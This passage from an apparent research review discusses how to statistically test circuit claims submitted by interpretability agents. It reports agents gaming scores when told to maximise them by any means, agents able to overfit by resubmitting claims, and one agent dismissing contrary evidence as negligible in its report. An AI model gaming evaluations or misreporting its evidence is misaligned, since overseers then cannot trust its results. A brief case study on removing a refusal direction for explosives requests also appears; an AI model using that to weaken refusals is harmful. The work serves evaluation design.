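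Changing D or Π changes the claim under test. Asiaee demonstrated this on a small network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits, building smaller versions that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. To compare a smaller version with the original, Asiaee replaced each kept unit's activation, with probability p, by its value on another image, making the same swaps in both networks. The score was 1 if both networks then predicted the same digit.

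| How the 256 units were chosen | Agreement at p = 0.5 | Agreement at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Units whose activations vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Units merged by fitted linear maps | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Random units | 0.521 | 0.954 |

None of the compressed networks came near 0.90 when half the units were swapped, but several passed, including one that kept random units, when a tenth were swapped. A tester who required 0.90 with only a tenth of the units swapped would therefore accept a control that should fail.

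The score can also depend on the measure of disagreement. In another comparison at p = 0.5, Asiaee got a score of 0.674 by counting mismatched predictions and 0.578 with a clipped KL divergence, and the two confidence intervals didn't overlap. At p = 0.2 or below, the measure made no detectable difference. The tester has to settle all of this before the first run. Asiaee also recommends reporting results for several choices of Π, some mild and some severe.

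### A fixed number of tests

If the tester decides on the number of tests in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the answer. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, it limits the chance that the sample average is more than ε away from θ:

P(|sample average − θ| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable error probability δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

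For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69, so a margin of ±0.05 takes 3.69 / 0.005, or 738 tests. A margin of ±0.10 takes 185, and a margin of ±0.01 takes 18,445. The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so 738 random sentences give the same margin whether the template has a thousand possible sentences or 59 million.

Claims near the threshold need the most tests. Suppose the standard is 0.90 and the sample average is 0.93. After 738 tests the interval runs from 0.88 to 0.98, so the tester can't accept the claim. Raising the lower end to 0.90 requires a margin of 0.03, which takes 2,050 tests in total if the average stays the same.

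A tester who scans 20 heads and reports whichever ones pass has to split the error budget among the 20 claims. Each claim gets δ = 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which raises the number of interventions per claim from 738 to 1,337. The increase is modest because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims. The split is unnecessary when one claim makes several predictions and the tester accepts it only if all of them hold, because a false claim then has to pass every test.

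### An earlier attempt at formal tests

With these intervals, too few tests produce a wide margin, so the circuit claim is not accepted. Two years earlier, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduced formal tests for circuits. In the three strictest, the circuit claim stood unless there was enough evidence against it.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either side of one half.
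- Independence: with the circuit ablated, the score of what remains has no statistical relationship to the full model's score.
- Minimality: deleting any edge of the circuit changes its score noticeably more than deleting an edge from a random path that the tester has added.

They applied the tests to six circuits that other researchers had described. Two were hard-coded into small transformers, so the right answer was known.

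| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means that the data did not reject the hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, and a small sample has little power to reject it. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real flaw. An agent that had to pass such a test would be more likely to pass with fewer prompts, which is the wrong incentive. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that did slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail.

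Their two more flexible tests require evidence for the circuit claim, which comes from comparing the circuit with random ones. The first requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. To show this with 95% confidence using 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The second tests whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating random edges. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, and all but the Python documentation circuit passed when the edges came from the whole model.

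So the best-known circuit in the field failed every strict test and passed the lenient ones. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of its edges without much effect, and about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit. Whether an agent's claim of the same quality gets accepted depends on which of these tests the tester picks.

### Stopping early

A tester who plans 738 tests can't rely on Hoeffding's inequality if they stop after 300 because the average looks excellent. The inequality covers one look, at a number of tests fixed in advance, and each additional look is another chance for luck to push the average over the threshold. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) after every observation is certain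 to eventually find a "significant" effect, even when none exists.

A confidence sequence repairs this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, which all contain θ at the same time with probability 1 − δ. The tester can look after every run and stop whenever the interval is good enough. Asiaee's simplest version spreads the error budget over every possible sample size:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

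These amounts add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. At each n, the tester uses Hoeffding's bound with δₙ in place of δ. The freedom to stop raises the number of tests needed for a margin of ±0.05 from 738 to 4,172.

Betting brings the cost down. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, explains the underlying quantity, the e-value, as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the tester wants to show that θ is above 0.90. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and, after each test, multiplies it by

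1 + λ(Y − 0.90)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the tester chooses before seeing Y. With λ = 0.5, a score of 1 multiplies the capital by 1.05, and a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.55. If θ is really 0.90 or lower, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore accept the claim with 95% confidence as soon as the capital reaches 20, at whatever point that happens. An unbroken run of 62 perfect scores is enough. A single failure wipes out the gains from about twelve successes.

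Asiaee's version adjusts λ as results come in, up to a maximum of 0.5. On the digit network with no units removed, which always agrees with itself, it certified 0.90 after 64 tests, while the Hoeffding sequence took 889. It reduces the number of tests most when nearly all the scores are alike, because the Hoeffding margin does not depend on how much the scores vary.

Asiaee then applied both methods to IOI in GPT-2 small. The score is the normalised recovery after patching in a set of heads from the clean run.

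| Heads restored | Estimated recovery | Tests to certify 0.90 (betting) | Tests to certify 0.95 (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With the Hoeffding sequence, the 13-head circuit took 1,875 tests to reach 0.90, and the 3-head and 7-head circuits had not reached it after 2,000 tests. About a hundred runs take little compute, even for a model much larger than GPT-2 small.

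The table also shows that a 0.90 standard is easy to meet here. The three heads are the name movers, whose output already contains the answer, so copying that output in from the clean run restores nearly everything. All five circuits pass after almost the same number of interventions, and the result is no evidence that the other ten heads belong in the circuit.

Asiaee checked whether the guarantee holds under early stopping by simulating a tester who looked at the interval after every 10 tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand. Over 500 simulations with nominal 95% confidence, the betting interval contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

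E-values from separate experiments can also be multiplied. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), agents run a series of tests on one hypothesis and accept it once the product of the e-values is large enough. Three tests with e-values of 4, 2 and 3 give 24, which exceeds the threshold of 20 although no single test does. The proof requires that if the hypothesis is false, the effect each test looks for is also absent. Circuit claims can easily violate this condition. In the John and Mary example, claims A and B predict the same drop when the recipient comes first, so those sentences could give high e-values for A even if A were false. The product should include only experiments for which the rival claims predict different results.

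### Aiming at suspected failures

A tester who suspects that the circuit fails on a certain kind of prompt will want to test more of those. A plain average over the results would then be too low. Asiaee's remedy is to mix the two aims. A share α of the tests goes wherever the tester likes, the rest follow the original distribution, and each score gets a weight:

weight = probability under the original distribution / probability actually used

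Suppose a claim about Qwen's entity-binding circuit covers questions about eight boxes equally, and the tester suspects the eighth. The tester gives a share α = 0.3 of the tests to that box and spreads the rest equally over all eight, so the eighth box receives 38.75% of the tests and each of the others 8.75%. Asiaee reweights interventions, but the arithmetic is the same for prompts. Scores for the eighth box get a weight of 0.125 / 0.3875, or 0.32, and the others get 1.43. Suppose also that each box's average score equals the faithfulness that Rai and colleagues measured for the first-box circuit on that box. The unweighted average would be 0.57, and the weighted average would be 0.70, the same as from testing all boxes equally. No weight can exceed 1 / (1 − α), which keeps one lucky result from dominating the average.

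Aiming makes the average noisier because it weights the tests unevenly. Asiaee compared random sampling with two aimed strategies, one favouring units with strong connections to the next layer and the other favouring units involved in earlier disagreements, using five runs of each. Certifying that a network with a true agreement of about 0.92 was above 0.90 took a median of 1,217 tests with random sampling, 1,708 when favouring strong connections, and 3,800 when favouring earlier disagreements. Showing that a network with an agreement of about 0.55 was below 0.70 took medians of 88, 201 and 118 tests, respectively.

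Asiaee describes aiming as more useful for finding failures than for certifying good scores, but random sampling had the better median on both tasks. Aiming had little room to help because nearly half of all random swaps already produced a failure. It should help more when failures are uncommon, but these runs did not test that.

Sometimes the tester picks cases by judgement and doesn't know how probable each one was, so the weights can't be computed. Zhou and colleagues show that such a tester can't estimate the average but can still test the claim that every reasonably common group of inputs scores at least, say, 0.90. The tester names a group, such as sentences about romantic objects, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the model fails there. If the tester bets as though the group's true success rate were 0.50, a failure multiplies the capital by 0.50 / 0.10, or 5, and a success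 multiplies it by 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56. Two failures in a row multiply the capital by 25, which refutes the claim.

Refuting a broad claim can therefore take very few tests. Surviving such an audit is weaker evidence, because it shows only that this tester's way of choosing groups didn't find a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that survival supports the broad claim only if the tester's strategy would eventually find a bad group whenever one exists.

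### Resubmitting a failed claim

So far the claim has stayed fixed during testing. An agent that learns its claim failed, revises it and resubmits it is using the test as training data. The same thing happens in machine-learning competitions. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that a team's score on a hidden dataset can keep improving while its model's real performance does not.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measured how much reusing held-out data can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked the 500 strongest, and combined their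 votes in a classifier that scored over 63% on the held-out examples. An agent could overfit a circuit to the test prompts in the same way, by submitting edges one at a time and combining those that happened to help.

The proposed solution, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. For each question, it computes the average on the training set and on the held-out set.

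1. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the result held up.
2. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
3. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst can ask a huge number of questions if few of them draw on the budget. The safe budget grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out examples. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave accuracies within its 0.04 threshold of the truth, although Dwork and colleagues had set the parameters lower than their proof requires.

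Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose a simpler method for researchers who only want to confirm a few hypotheses. The tester returns only "pass" or "fail". If a false hypothesis has probability p of passing each time, and the researcher makes up to s submissions and stops after k passes, the chance of accepting anything false is at most sᵏp. An agent that may submit 20 times and stops at its first pass therefore needs p = 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which takes the same 1,337 tests as for 20 separate claims. If it may collect three passes, p has to be 0.05 / 20³, and the number of tests rises to 2,536.

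Withholding the score probably does little harm to an honest agent. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. After each submission, some agents saw a score and others learned only whether they had beaten their previous best. The agents without scores did as well or slightly better on data that no agent had seen. Even the agents that saw scores didn't noticeably overfit. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was over 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

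This result is reassuring about ordinary feedback, but it comes from validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. For yes-or-no feedback with up to 50 submissions and seven improvements, their bound gives a margin of ±0.047 on the seventh improvement with 5,000 examples. With 738 examples, the margin would be ±0.12, too wide for most verdicts.

Systems for agent research often hide the held-out data from agents but still show them their scores on it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. A separate evaluator scores each attempt on held-out data that the agents can't see and posts the result to a leaderboard, which the agents read before their next attempt. This is a good way to search for a method, but judging the winner requires data that contributed to none of those scores.

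For circuit claims, it is usually better to use fresh prompts for every attempt. Reusing a test set saves examples but not computation, because a revised claim names different components and the tester has to run new interventions anyway. With new prompts, the tester can also show the agent the old results in full. Telling the agent only whether it passed is still useful when people have to write or check the prompts.

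The number of attempts matters even with fresh prompts, because 20 independent tries at a 5% test give a false claim a 64% chance of passing at least once. The tester can set a limit of 20 submissions and use 1,337 tests for each. Without a limit, the schedule from the confidence sequence also works for attempts, with the j-th attempt receiving 6δ / (π²j²) of the error budget. At a margin of ±0.05, the first attempt takes 838 tests and the tenth takes 1,759. Later attempts need more tests, but the agent can always try again, which seems right because its second version may be a real improvement.

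The agent also learns from a failure which variants the tester used, so the tester should include some new variants in the next round, along with new prompts of the kind that failed.

### A precise estimate of the wrong thing

Asiaee states that the method solves only the estimation problem. It certifies an average for a given measure and distribution, but it can't guarantee that the measure captures the mechanism or that the explanation has the right causal structure. On sentences that introduce the recipient first, for example, a larger sample would shrink the margin of error, but claims A and B would both still pass.

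## What happened when held-out interventions were the test?

No published study seems to have frozen an agent's circuit claim and then accepted or rejected it based on held-out interventions. Khan and colleagues graded agents' explanations against known answers, and Haklay and colleagues compared them with published descriptions. Khadka ran new checks, but on circuits produced by a trained policy that outputs no description of what the components do.

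Two studies from the autumn of 2026 come closest to testing agents' circuit claims with held-out interventions. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) froze predictions about how five models write wrong signs in mathematics and tested them by intervening on new cases, but it does not present the claim as an agent's work. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), agents made the claims and a separate evaluator tested them, but each claim concerned a single feature.

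### Sign errors in mathematics

Qwen-2.5-72B got the determinant of a 4×4 matrix wrong because of one sign error. It wrote a sum of four terms whose signs should alternate, but put a minus before the third. That turned −120 into +120 and gave 323 instead of 83. The rest of the arithmetic was correct.

Agarwal and colleagues collected sign errors in determinants and in integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied. They gave five open models 18,145 problems in total, kept the solutions in which the first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign, and added correct solutions for comparison. They used 1,000 of the resulting 3,253 cases to look for the mechanism and reserved the other 2,253 for testing. They also removed matrices that occurred in both batches, which eliminated 59 of Qwen's 206 errors.

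Each experiment replayed the model's own solution up to the token before the sign. The score was the lead, meaning the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the opposite sign. In most discovery cases the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network, and two or three late MLP layers contributed most to it. The claim was that these layers write the sign along a single direction:

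d = u(−) − u(+)

Here u(−) and u(+) are the vectors the model uses to score the two tokens, and d is then adjusted for the model's final normalisation and scaled to length 1. To test the claim, the researchers edited the output h of two of the late layers:

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

At α = 1 this deletes the part of the output along d. At α = 3 it reverses and doubles that part, so a layer that pushed towards minus now pushes twice as hard towards plus. The table shows how many held-out errors changed from a minus sign to a plus at α = 3, next to the share of determinant errors whose lead peaked in the last quarter of the network.

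| Model | Errors that peak late | Signs flipped, determinants | Signs flipped, integration by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

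The 13 of 14 result is the most striking but also the least precise, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 66% to nearly 100%. Flips also did not always fix an error, since the original sign was already correct in 9 of Llama's 42 flips on determinants.

The control edits had little effect. A random direction of matched size flipped one sign in 4,215 runs on error cases. In a test of single layers at α = 2, editing Llama's layer 50, in the middle of the network, flipped 2 of 204 errors, while the same edit at layer 79 flipped 32.

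Both controls are fairly easy to beat, though. The direction d comes from the scores for "−" and "+", so almost any edit along it near the end of the network will change those two scores, while an edit along a random direction will hardly affect them. Applying the same edit at other late layers would have been a harder comparison. The ablation experiment had a better control. Ablating five chosen layers together reduced the lead on Llama's held-out determinant errors by 4.25 logits, more than ablating any of 40 random sets of five layers.

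The researchers also made the same edit to correct solutions. In Llama it changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants to plus signs, and changed none of 72 correct plus signs. So the direction carries information about which sign to write, not whether the sign is wrong. The edit was less selective in Mistral, where it also ruined 42 of 53 correct plus signs. Most of these results fit an account in which the late layers write signs, rather than one in which they contain a fault that steering repairs.

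In one patching experiment, a matched control showed that an apparent repair came mostly from the mix of plus and minus signs among the correct solutions. The researchers averaged Llama's layer-79 activations over correct solutions and copied the average into the error cases, which lowered the wrong sign's lead by 1.81 logits and flipped 27 of 189 signs. When they averaged only over correct solutions with the same sign as the error, the lead rose by 1.00 logits and only 8 signs flipped.

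### Twenty-nine frozen predictions

Before measuring anything on a model's held-out cases, Agarwal and colleagues committed a document to git, which keeps a dated record of changes. The document fixed the layers, the direction, the test cases and six predictions, nearly all of which had a numerical threshold for passing. The commit also included the held-out cases. The researchers allowed themselves to restart a run if it crashed, but not if they disliked its result.

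The predictions covered where in the network the lead peaks, whether the chosen layers push towards the written sign, whether the direction separates minus cases from plus cases, and what ablation, edits to correct solutions and steering would do. With five models this makes 30 checks, but they withdrew one of Gemma's bars before taking any measurement. The models passed 23 of the remaining 29. These are the six failures:

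| Model | Frozen prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Lead peaks at layer 55 or later in at least 50% of errors on each task | 42.9% and 39.7% |
| Gemma | Layers 55 and 58 both push towards the written sign | Layer 55 does, layer 58 pushes against it |
| Gemma | Minus cases score lower than plus cases along the direction | Order reversed at layers 58 and 60 |
| Gemma | Ablation lowers the lead by at least 1.5 logits and beats random ablation in 30% of cases | 1.235 logits and 26.2% |
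| Mistral | Lead peaks at layer 30 or later in at least 60% of errors in integration by parts | 55.7% |
| Qwen | Minus cases score lower than plus cases at layers 75 and 78 | Order reversed there, as predicted only at layer 79 |

The researchers count Qwen's failure as a clear miss and the other five as near-misses, using margins they had also fixed in advance. They attribute Gemma's four failures to a poor choice of layers. They had frozen layers 55 and 58, but layers 58 and 60 were the strongest writers on the held-out cases. They kept the frozen layers for scoring and accepted the failures.

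Gemma's steering results come from layers 58 and 60, but the appendices give different accounts of which pair of layers the researchers had frozen. If they added layer 60 because of held-out data, Gemma's 17 of 41 and 15 of 28 are not fully held-out results. The same doubt applies to its one confirmed prediction, on steering, because the number of flips matches the total from that run.

The total of 23 is hard to interpret because some bars were much easier than others. Gemma's steering prediction required only 5% of the signs to flip. Qwen's had no minimum and required only that the lead fall steadily as α increased while the control stayed flat. The researchers added Llama's steering test after the freeze and label it exploratory. The 13 of 14 result isn't among the 29 checks because Llama's entries cover only determinants. A separate frozen document for Llama on integration by parts had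 12 bars, and the model met 11.

The tests fell short of the proposal mainly because the same people found the mechanism, set the bars for passing, held the test cases and ran the tests. Readers can use the public commits to check that the predictions came before the results, but not that the bars were hard to meet. The researchers also had no rule for combining several predictions into one verdict. Gemma failed four of its five scored checks and passed the one that involved steering, and the frozen documents include no way to decide whether to accept the claim about Gemma.

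The steering scores also cover only one token. The researchers tried letting the models write the rest of the solution after the edit, but at high doses the text often ended without a readable final answer. The results therefore show that a sign changed, but not that the model went on to solve the problem.

### The model that resisted

Phi-4 had the highest share of late peaks and almost no flips. In their frozen document for Phi-4, Agarwal and colleagues had predicted that ablation would do little and that steering would flip at most 10% of the errors. Three of the model's six passes are therefore correct predictions that an intervention would fail.

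On held-out determinant errors, the edit lowered Phi-4's lead by an average of 8.96 logits, compared with 4.52 for Llama. But Phi-4 had a much larger lead to begin with. Its median lead on determinants in the discovery cases was 17.8 logits, while most of the other models had medians between about 5.5 and 7.5. At α = 3 the edit cut the lead roughly in half whatever its size, and the only two discovery cases that flipped had started with leads of 3.5 and 3.75.

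Phi-4 also spreads the push towards the written sign over more layers. About 15 late MLP layers contribute, and the two that the researchers steered account for only 19% of the push on determinants. Ablating all 15 lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits. A much stronger edit to one layer, at α = 12, flipped 12 of 57 errors. Even doses calculated separately for each error from its own response flipped only 5 of 10 determinant cases. These analyses explain the failure, but the researchers ran them afterwards on discovery data, so they were not part of the test.

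The researchers conclude that finding a circuit's location does not guarantee that steering there will work, which bears on whether a correct claim could fail an acceptance test. But their measure of location is coarse, because a lead that peaks in the last quarter of a 40-layer network could come from two layers or from fifteen. Phi-4 scores best on this measure, but its circuit is the most spread out of the five.

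### Agents looking for one feature

Tan and colleagues gave agents a concept, such as "Portuguese", and asked them to find the feature that best represents it in a given layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. A sparse autoencoder had learned 131,072 features at that layer. An agent could send up to 64 texts at a time to a tool that reported which features were active on them and how strongly. The agent could test as many candidates as it liked within an hour and then submitted one feature number. Each of ten agents attempted 20 such tasks three times.

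The evaluator kept back three kinds of text: examples of the concept, confusable texts such as English writing about Portuguese, and unrelated texts. It also kept back 20 instructions to use for steering, and the number of a reference feature that the researchers had chosen. It calculated three scores after the submission:

rank = 100 × 2r(expert) / (r(agent) + r(expert))

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

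steering = 100 × max(0, (T(feature) − max(T(unsteered), T(random))) / 4)

In the first score, r is a feature's average rank among all 131,072 features, sorted by how active they are on the concept texts. In the second, the AUROC measures how well the feature separates concept texts from control texts. Guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100. For the third, the evaluator steered the model along the feature's direction while it followed the instructions. T is the average of GPT-4o's ratings, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept appeared in each response. GPT-4o was not told which responses came from steering.

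The random control is a direction of the same length, added at the same strength. Because the higher of the two comparison ratings is subtracted, a feature gets no credit for an effect that any large steering vector would produce. When steered with the reference feature for Portuguese, Gemma introduced itself with "Olá! Eu sou o Gemma" (hello, I am Gemma). A random direction would hardly ever produce Portuguese, so this control is easy to beat for languages. Steering with another feature from the same dictionary would be a more closely matched control.

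| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference feature | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |

The best agents found features that were nearly as selective as the reference but had about half its effect on what the model wrote. Part of this difference may have arisen because the agents' tools let them measure activations but not steer. They had to choose features from observational evidence, and the evaluator judged those features on a causal test.

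Tan and colleagues had already checked the reference features on the evaluation texts, which gives the reference scores an advantage and means the 98.92 is not a held-out result. The reference feature's steering strength was fixed in advance, while an agent's feature got the strength that worked best on five other prompts, provided the outputs stayed coherent. The steering score doesn't penalise broken text. For property listings, Kimi K3's feature steered better than the narrower one that GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had preferred, but 52.5% of its outputs were broken, compared with 32.5% for the narrower one.

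Several of the failures would have been hard to spot from a report alone. In one Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a sentence about going to the bakery in three languages. The feature it chose had an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese version and 4.50 on the English one, but the agent submitted the feature despite this evidence against it. On the evaluator's texts, the feature scored 41.7 for selectivity and 0 for steering. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for descriptions of clinical symptoms that was highly active on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible in its report.

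The same agents also sometimes tested their candidates well. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a feature for cats, it rejected a candidate that was active on sentences about cats but even more active on "Copycat killer". It submitted the reference feature in 25 of its 60 attempts. In 27 of the other 35, it tested that feature directly but chose another, so most of its misses came from how it weighed the candidates rather than from failing to find the right one.

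The test is better sealed than in the sign study because the agents never saw the evaluation texts and didn't write the code that ran the interventions. But it only tests the claim that one feature represents a concept the researchers had named. An agent didn't have to say how the feature affects later layers, where its account stops holding or what steering would do. The result is also a score from 0 to 100 with no pass mark, so it can be used to rank agents but not to decide whether to believe a particular submission.

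### Agents that mark their own work

Most interpretability agents test their claims with experiments they design themselves. InterpAgent, from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), starts with a feature and a rough label. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 that should not, records the activations, and scores the label on seven metrics. It then writes better labels and repeats the process. Steering is optional and by default does not affect how labels are ranked.

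Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original label with the revised ones after up to four rounds. A revised label ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With one original and four revisions, a revision would rank first 80% of the time if all five labels were equally good. Gemini and Claude are close to that figure and GPT-4o mini is below it, so the overall comparison is not evidence that testing improved the labels. The revisions may still be better in particular cases. For one feature, the original label was about technology and troubleshooting, and every revision added that the text was in informal French.

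In one case study on safety, the agent found a direction in Gemma-2-2B-it linked to requests about explosives, and subtracting it made the model less likely to refuse such a request. The same edit left ordinary answers and the refusal of an unrelated illicit request intact. This is a causal check of the agent's finding, but it covers only one direction and very few prompts.

*PatternMiner* (2026) describes a small experiment on whether intervention results help an agent. Two sessions of GPT-6.1 Sol were asked to choose the most influential set of attention heads in a small model. One session saw only the model's outputs, which didn't distinguish the candidate sets, so it picked the first on the list. The other also saw the effect of patching each head from a paired example, and picked the set with the largest sum of individual effects. The evaluation compared both choices with random sets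 of heads. The design is a good way to test how much causal evidence helps, but with one session per condition the outcome could be luck. Adding up individual effects can also mislead when heads back each other up, as some do in Llama's addition circuit.

### Pass bars in other interpretability papers

Researchers in related areas have also started to set their criteria in advance. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied small language models that learn a rule during training and then lose it, such as continuing "Sue cried because" with "she". They registered 42 predictions before reading the relevant data. Of these, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. They had also listed seven results that would count against their main claims, and two of those occurred.

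The unscoreable category would be useful for circuit claims. Li and Sreedhar refused to score a prediction if the measuring instrument had failed its own check or the intervention had damaged unrelated abilities. In one experiment they edited the training data to destroy the pronoun rule, and the rule disappeared as predicted. But in two of the three runs the edit also harmed abilities unrelated to pronouns, so they did not count the success. A tester could likewise treat an ablation that wrecks the whole model as unscoreable. The frozen plan has to state the conditions for this.

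*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) goes further by archiving the wording of a claim for each possible outcome, including failure, along with the thresholds, before any measurements were taken. All three checks in the first stage failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage, as the plan required. When an agent freezes a circuit claim, it could likewise state which narrower claim it would still make if a given prediction failed.

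A registered criterion can still be impossible to fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four criteria for a complete description of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. Two of them look much like the test proposed for agents: the predicted effects of patching each component had to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99, and so did the predicted effects of ablation. The description passed both, but McCann explains that it could not have failed, because it was the trained network itself with labels attached, and the formula for the predictions is mathematically equal to the measurement apart from rounding.

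Only one of the four bars was a real test on the original network. It required the outputs of an ideal bracket-tracking algorithm to match the network's almost exactly, and the difference was 1.74 times the allowed amount. McCann also applied the patching and ablation bars to copies of the network from other training runs, where the predictions could be wrong, and the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69. A tester can find out whether a bar is demanding by submitting a claim known to be wrong, such as one that names the right components but swaps their roles, and checking that it fails.

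## How can a wrong claim pass?

McCann's patching and ablation tests could not fail on the original network, so passing them was not evidence for the claim. A wrong claim can also pass a test that could have rejected it, even if the agent committed to the claim before somebody else tested it with new interventions on new prompts. More tests of the same kind rarely help, because the problem is usually the score, the choice of intervention or the form of the claim.

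### The score can favour the worse circuit

A pass mark makes sense only if better circuits get better scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They gave each circuit a faithfulness score and a behaviour score, using a separate set of 100 prompts for each. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, where lower is better. For the behaviour score, they resampled the activations outside the circuit from other prompts and usually measured the share of prompts on which the circuit gave the full model's answer. They counted a pair as misranked when the circuit with the better faithfulness score had the lower behaviour score.

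They ran four discovery algorithms up to 30 times each on IOI, the greater-than task, Python documentation and acronyms. The table shows the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked for each method of replacing the activations outside the circuit.

| Discovery algorithm | Activations from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
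| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A coin toss would misrank at most half of the pairs, so the score carries some information. Among the misranked pairs in the first column, the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher had a behaviour score only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points lower on average. Most behaviour scores come from 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations), so one point is three answers. Some of these misrankings are probably noise between nearly equal circuits.

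Other errors were much larger. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping some edges of a published circuit for edges outside it. On the greater-than task, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of these pairs when measured with resampled activations and 53.4% when measured with zeros. When the ranking with zeros was wrong, the circuit ranked higher was worse by an average of 25.5 points. An agent that used zeros to choose among these circuits would do no better than chance. In one small transformer with a known mechanism, zeros misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one, with an average loss of 61 points.

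Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to context distortion. Replacing the activations outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components compute something they would not compute in the full model. An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attention head switches on when its input exceeds 3.5. In the full model, component A contributes 3 and component X contributes 1, so the input is 4. X contributes 1 on every prompt, so it carries no information about the answer. Circuit B contains A, the head and a component that the model needs on the hardest third of the prompts. Circuit W contains A, the head and X.

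1. With resampling, X's replacement comes from another prompt, where X also contributes 1. The head switches on in both circuits. B handles all the prompts and W fails on the hardest third.
2. With zeros, the head in B receives only 3 and stays off, so B fails on every prompt. W has kept X, so it still handles two thirds of them.

A tester who used zeros with a pass mark of 0.6 would accept W and reject B. Someone might object that X belongs in the circuit because the head can't work without it. Geng and colleagues suggest that circuit descriptions should distinguish the components that do the computation from the supporting inputs they depend on.

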